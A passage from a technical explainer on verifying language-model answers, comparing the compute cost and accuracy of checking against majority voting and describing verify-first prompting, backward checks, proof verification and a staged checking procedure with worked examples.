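The trained verifiers wrote up to twice as much as the solver, so λ, the compute for one check relative to one solution, was 2. With 32 checks, each solution takes 65 times as much compute as an unchecked one, and four checked solutions take as much as a vote among 260 unchecked ones. Earlier comparisons counted only the solutions, which made checking look efficient.

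| Model | Questions | Compute needed to match voting | Gain over voting's best result | Compute needed for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to verify | MATH | 8 times | 3.8% | 128 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained to verify | MATH | 64 times | 5.4% | 512 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | 4 times | 1.7% | 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% | 16 times |

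Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions for Llama-3.1-8B, so a larger compute budget can only help if some of it goes to checks. Checking helped more on hard questions. On the AIME 2024 competition, it almost doubled the success rate of voting, but used 256 times the compute. Singhi and colleagues estimated that the best number of solutions grows as the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution as the budget to the power 0.39. Ten times the budget means about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

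### What 2026 adds

Later results suggest that these multiples depend heavily on the model and on how the checking is done. In the *ODSA* experiments, a single call read summaries of all the solutions and chose the best, instead of separate calls checking each one. The test ran 50 expert-written questions from Humanity's Last Exam three times each, at roughly the same cost per question as voting. This method scored 74.7% against 65.3% for voting with DeepSeek V4 Flash, and 53.3% against 49.3% with GPT-OSS-120B. With Gemma 4 31B it scored 37.3%, below both voting (44.7%) and answering once (42.7%). With so few questions, the smaller differences don't mean much.

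Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) also found, in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, that reading candidate answers together saved money. Their models scored the candidates in random groups of four over several rounds. On mathematics and puzzles, this matched or beat the best accuracy of the strongest earlier method and cost 17% to 41% less.

They also worked out what extra rounds can't fix. If a wrong candidate outscores a right one with probability p, the error splits into two parts:

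p = p² + p(1 − p)

The verifier's ranking error has a systematic part and a noise part. More scoring reduced the noise, but the systematic part levelled off. An extrapolation from these results puts the systematic part at 91% to 99% of the error at very large budgets. Anchoring would be part of the systematic error if the same candidate answer sways the verifier every time.

Iyengar tested an adaptation of Singhi and colleagues' rule for dividing the budget. It came within 0.05 points of the best possible split on MATH-500 but fell 1.2 points short on GPQA. Each check was a call to one of eight judges, picked at random. With 64 candidates per question, taking the majority of nine calls instead of one added 4.8 points on GPQA but almost nothing on MATH-500, where most judges accept many of the same wrong answers. He advises choosing the split from a small labelled pilot, because every fixed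 rule he tried did badly in at least one setting.

An elaborate direct check may not beat voting. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, tested a verifier that rewrites an answer as separate steps and has several judges examine them. It wrote about 45,000 tokens per GPQA question, about the length of eight and a half solutions. They compared it with a vote among eight solutions, in which the winning answer was accepted only if enough solutions agreed. Both methods accepted an answer on 35% of attempts. The accepted answers were right 87.6% of the time with the verifier and 82.9% with voting, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −8 to +19 percentage points.

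Some verifiers are more accurate when they answer a question themselves than when they choose among candidate answers. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) compared the two methods on questions about videos, with the same verifier either choosing among eight candidates or answering without seeing them. On one benchmark, Muse Spark 1.1 beat the majority vote by 7.9 points when it chose, and was another 1.1 points more accurate when it answered the question itself. On a harder benchmark, the candidates gave GPT-5.6 Sol useful evidence, raising its score from 54.1% alone to 62.0%. The majority vote scored 58.9%.

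### When checking is easier than solving

With a candidate answer, a verifier can also replace a search with a calculation. Finding a root of x³ − 4x² − 19x − 14 = 0 takes some work, but checking the candidate 7 takes one line: 343 − 196 − 133 − 14 = 0. A program can do this check, and a confident explanation won't affect the result. But the calculation shows only that 7 is a root. If the question asks for the largest root, the same check would also accept −1, which is the wrong answer.

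Models may find checking easier than solving even without such a shortcut. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematical experts graded all 1,860 steps. Each model then judged the steps of its own solutions. On most problems, it judged a larger share of steps accurately than it had written correctly.

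This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a model marks all its own steps as correct, its judging accuracy equals the share of steps it got right. A higher judging accuracy shows only that the model flagged more wrong steps than correct ones. The error rates are more informative, and they can be calculated from two summary scores in the paper, which cover the steps of all 200 solutions.

| Verifier | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
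|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 6% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 38% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 2% |

All four rarely reject a correct step, and they differ mainly in how many wrong ones they accept. Stronger models have since replaced these, but the pattern is a reason for caution about using a cheap model for direct checks. Moving gpt-oss-120B from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting raised its combined score for accepting correct steps and rejecting wrong ones from 61 to 75. A majority vote over as many as 16 quick judgments did little for the smaller gpt-oss-20B. Good direct checking therefore tends to raise V.

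Checking a factual answer is not always easier than producing one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) trained models on invented facts and found that they were better at verifying the facts than producing them only within a certain range of exposure to those facts.

### Verifying an arbitrary answer first

Wu and Yao (2025), in *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, tried to improve solving with a prompt that gives the model a possible answer and asks it to verify that answer before solving the problem. The answer can be arbitrary. They used "1" for every mathematics problem and a random option for multiple-choice science questions. They argue that working backwards from an answer, even a wrong one, reveals relationships that help with the solution.

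They tested eight Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on GSM8K, MATH500 and GPQA-Diamond. Verifying first beat ordinary step-by-step prompting throughout, though by less on GPQA. On average, the models wrote 46%, 37% and 22% more tokens on the three benchmarks. The method also helped two versions of GPT-5:

| Model and questions | Ordinary prompt | Verify first | Extra output tokens |
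|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano, MATH500 | 93.8% | 96.8% | 38% |
| GPT-5 Nano, GPQA-Diamond | 68.8% | 71.7% | 7% |
| GPT-5 Mini, MATH500 | 98.2% | 98.6% | 29% |
| GPT-5 Mini, GPQA-Diamond | 75.8% | 79.6% | 7% |

Showing a candidate may still do harm despite this result, because Wu and Yao measured whether the final solution was right, not how often the model accepted a wrong answer. The number 1 is also easier to reject than a near miss from a real solver with tidy working attached. When they offered the true answer instead, accuracy rose substantially. They take this as a sign that models can verify, but accuracy would also rise if a model favoured whatever answer it was shown.

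Their programming tests are closer to real checking, because the model verifies a program it has just written. On the MBPP benchmark, Qwen2.5-14B got 70.0% of tasks right with one ordinary call and 74.8% after verifying. At least one of the two programs, before or after verification, was right on 80.6% of tasks. If the first programs in this test were also right 70.0% of the time, the second call fixed 10.6% of tasks and broke 5.8%. The remaining 19.4% were wrong both times, which would be nearly two thirds of the tasks the first program got wrong. Verifying can therefore raise overall accuracy without fixing most of the wrong programs.

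### Working backwards from the candidate

A backward check uses the candidate answer without asking the model to judge it. In *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2024) hide a number in the question, tell the model to assume the candidate answer is correct, and ask for the hidden number. If the model recovers the original number, the candidate is consistent with the question.

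Suppose Leo starts with x apples, gives half away, buys 12, bakes 5 and ends with 11, the candidate answer. Then x ÷ 2 + 12 − 5 = 11, so x is 8. The original number was 20, so the candidate fails. A candidate of 17 gives x = 20 and passes. A program compares x with the original number, so the model gives no verdict that the candidate could influence.

The check can still repeat a misreading. A verifier that also adds the bag before halving solves (x + 12) ÷ 2 − 5 = 11, gets 20, and passes the wrong answer. The check can also reject a right answer when several numbers fit. If 50 eggs fill four boxes of 12, so would any number from 48 to 59, and the model cannot recover 50. This problem is worse when the hidden part is a phrase, and *Fill in the Blank* (2023) had to rely on people to judge the phrases that models proposed.

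Jiang and colleagues found that combining backward checks with majority voting was more accurate than voting alone on six mathematics datasets and three models. An earlier method, *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (2022), also hides a condition in arithmetic problems. For general questions, the model instead judges whether the candidate and all the conditions can be true together. This check applies more widely, but the candidate may sway the model's judgement.

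How much a backward check adds depends on the task. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tests a verifier trained to reason backward from the answer. On the number puzzle Countdown, using the verifier instead of majority voting to choose among sampled answers cut the error rate from 24.7% to 3.1%. On GSM8K, it made little difference overall. When most of the GSM8K samples were right, the verifier chose correctly 92.7% of the time, compared with 99.7% for voting.

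### Tasks with many valid answers

Two correct proofs of the same theorem can look completely different, as can two good essays on the same topic, like the programs in Zhou's test. Matching or voting on the text doesn't work for programs, proofs or essays, so something has to examine the candidate answer itself.

For a program, a developer can often have the verifier test behaviour instead. The verifier reads the task description, writes test inputs with their expected outputs, and commits to them before it sees the program, so the program can't influence the tests. But *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that test suites written by models in advance reject too many correct alternatives. Recognising a valid alternative is easier than thinking of all of them beforehand. When a program fails one of these tests, the test may need checking before the program is rejected.

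A verifier has to read a proof to check it, and asking it for specific errors helps. The OSVerify method, from *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), splits a proof into parts, proposes errors in them, and checks whether each one is real. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives results for gpt-oss-120B on three sets of proofs. The table shows how many invalid proofs each method rejected when it was allowed to reject at most 5% of the valid ones.

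| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall judgment | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote over 16 judgments | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify, with a trained error checker | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

The zeros presumably mean a single judgment couldn't reject any proofs without exceeding the 5% limit on wrongly rejected valid proofs. OSVerify also did at least as well as voting at every token budget tested, so extra computation doesn't fully explain its advantage. It may resist anchoring better because the final call checks one specific objection rather than whether a fluent proof seems right overall. Each set has only 35 to 50 valid proofs, though, so the limit allows only one or two wrong rejections.

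Even when a question has a single final answer, matching it doesn't show that the argument is sound. Gupta and colleagues had another language model audit the reasoning behind 105 answers that their verifier had accepted. In 25 cases, the answer matched the key but the auditor rejected the reasoning. No person checked the auditor's judgments, so some of those rejections may be mistakes.

An essay can't be matched against a correct answer or proved correct. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes the verifier for such work as an approximate judgement of quality, which can raise the average standard but can't guarantee that any one piece is good. A developer can have the verifier check an essay's factual claims one at a time without seeing the draft, as in chain-of-verification, but its judgement of style and structure can still be anchored.

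### A staged procedure

Raising the solver's token limit is worth trying before adding any of these checks. When Dip and colleagues sent only the most doubtful answers to a second pass, accuracy on MATH500 was 76.3%, using 7,104 tokens per question. Doubling the limit on the first attempt instead gave 76.0% with 5,124 tokens. Many of the original failures were answers that had been cut off. On a set of common-sense questions, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%, because the model changed correct answers to wrong ones.

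If a check is still needed, the methods can run in order of cost:

1. Run cheap local checks on every candidate. Substitute the answer into the equation, test units and limits, run the program, or ask a backward question. Let a program decide the result wherever possible.
2. Solve the question independently for candidates that pass, at least when a wrong answer would be costly or several candidates share the question. The advance probe of the solve rate shows whether this is worthwhile.
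3. Send disagreements to an outside reference, a decisive test or a person. For images, the test can be an observation that separates the two answers, as in MirageCheck.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate answers, each to a different question, and 700 are correct. The local checks reject 40% of the wrong ones and 1% of the correct ones. The verifier then agrees with 80% of the remaining correct candidates and 30% of the remaining wrong ones.

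| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 700 | 300 |
| Pass the local checks | 693 | 180 |
| Also match the independent solution | 554 | 54 |
| Pass the local checks but don't match | 139 | 126 |

About 91% of the matching candidates are correct, compared with 86% if the verifier skips the local checks. This assumes that the two stages miss different errors, which is more plausible for substitution than for a second reading by the same model. The two stages save few tokens because most candidates are correct and go on to the second stage. If a local check takes 300 tokens, the two stages use about 5.6 million tokens, compared with 6.1 million for solving every question.

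Disputed candidates go to a third stage instead of being rejected outright, because more than half of them are correct.

If the third stage can't handle every disagreement, its cost can determine which cases it takes. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best policy for a well-calibrated score is to accept above an upper threshold, reject below a lower one, and pay for the expensive check in between. Suppose that check costs $1, a false acceptance $20 and a false rejection $4. Accepting a candidate that is right with probability w costs $20 × (1 − w) on average, which is less than $1 when w is above 95%. Rejecting it costs $4 × w on average, which is less than $1 when w is below 25%.

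An anchored verifier breaks this rule where it matters most, because it gives high scores to persuasive wrong candidates, which would then skip the more demanding check. The procedure above therefore solves the question again for candidates that have passed as well as for doubtful ones. Because Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm doesn't assume good calibration, it also sends a small random share of the confident cases to the more demanding check and adjusts the thresholds when it finds mistakes. The staged procedure would need the same kind of sample to find the 54 wrong candidates that passed both stages.
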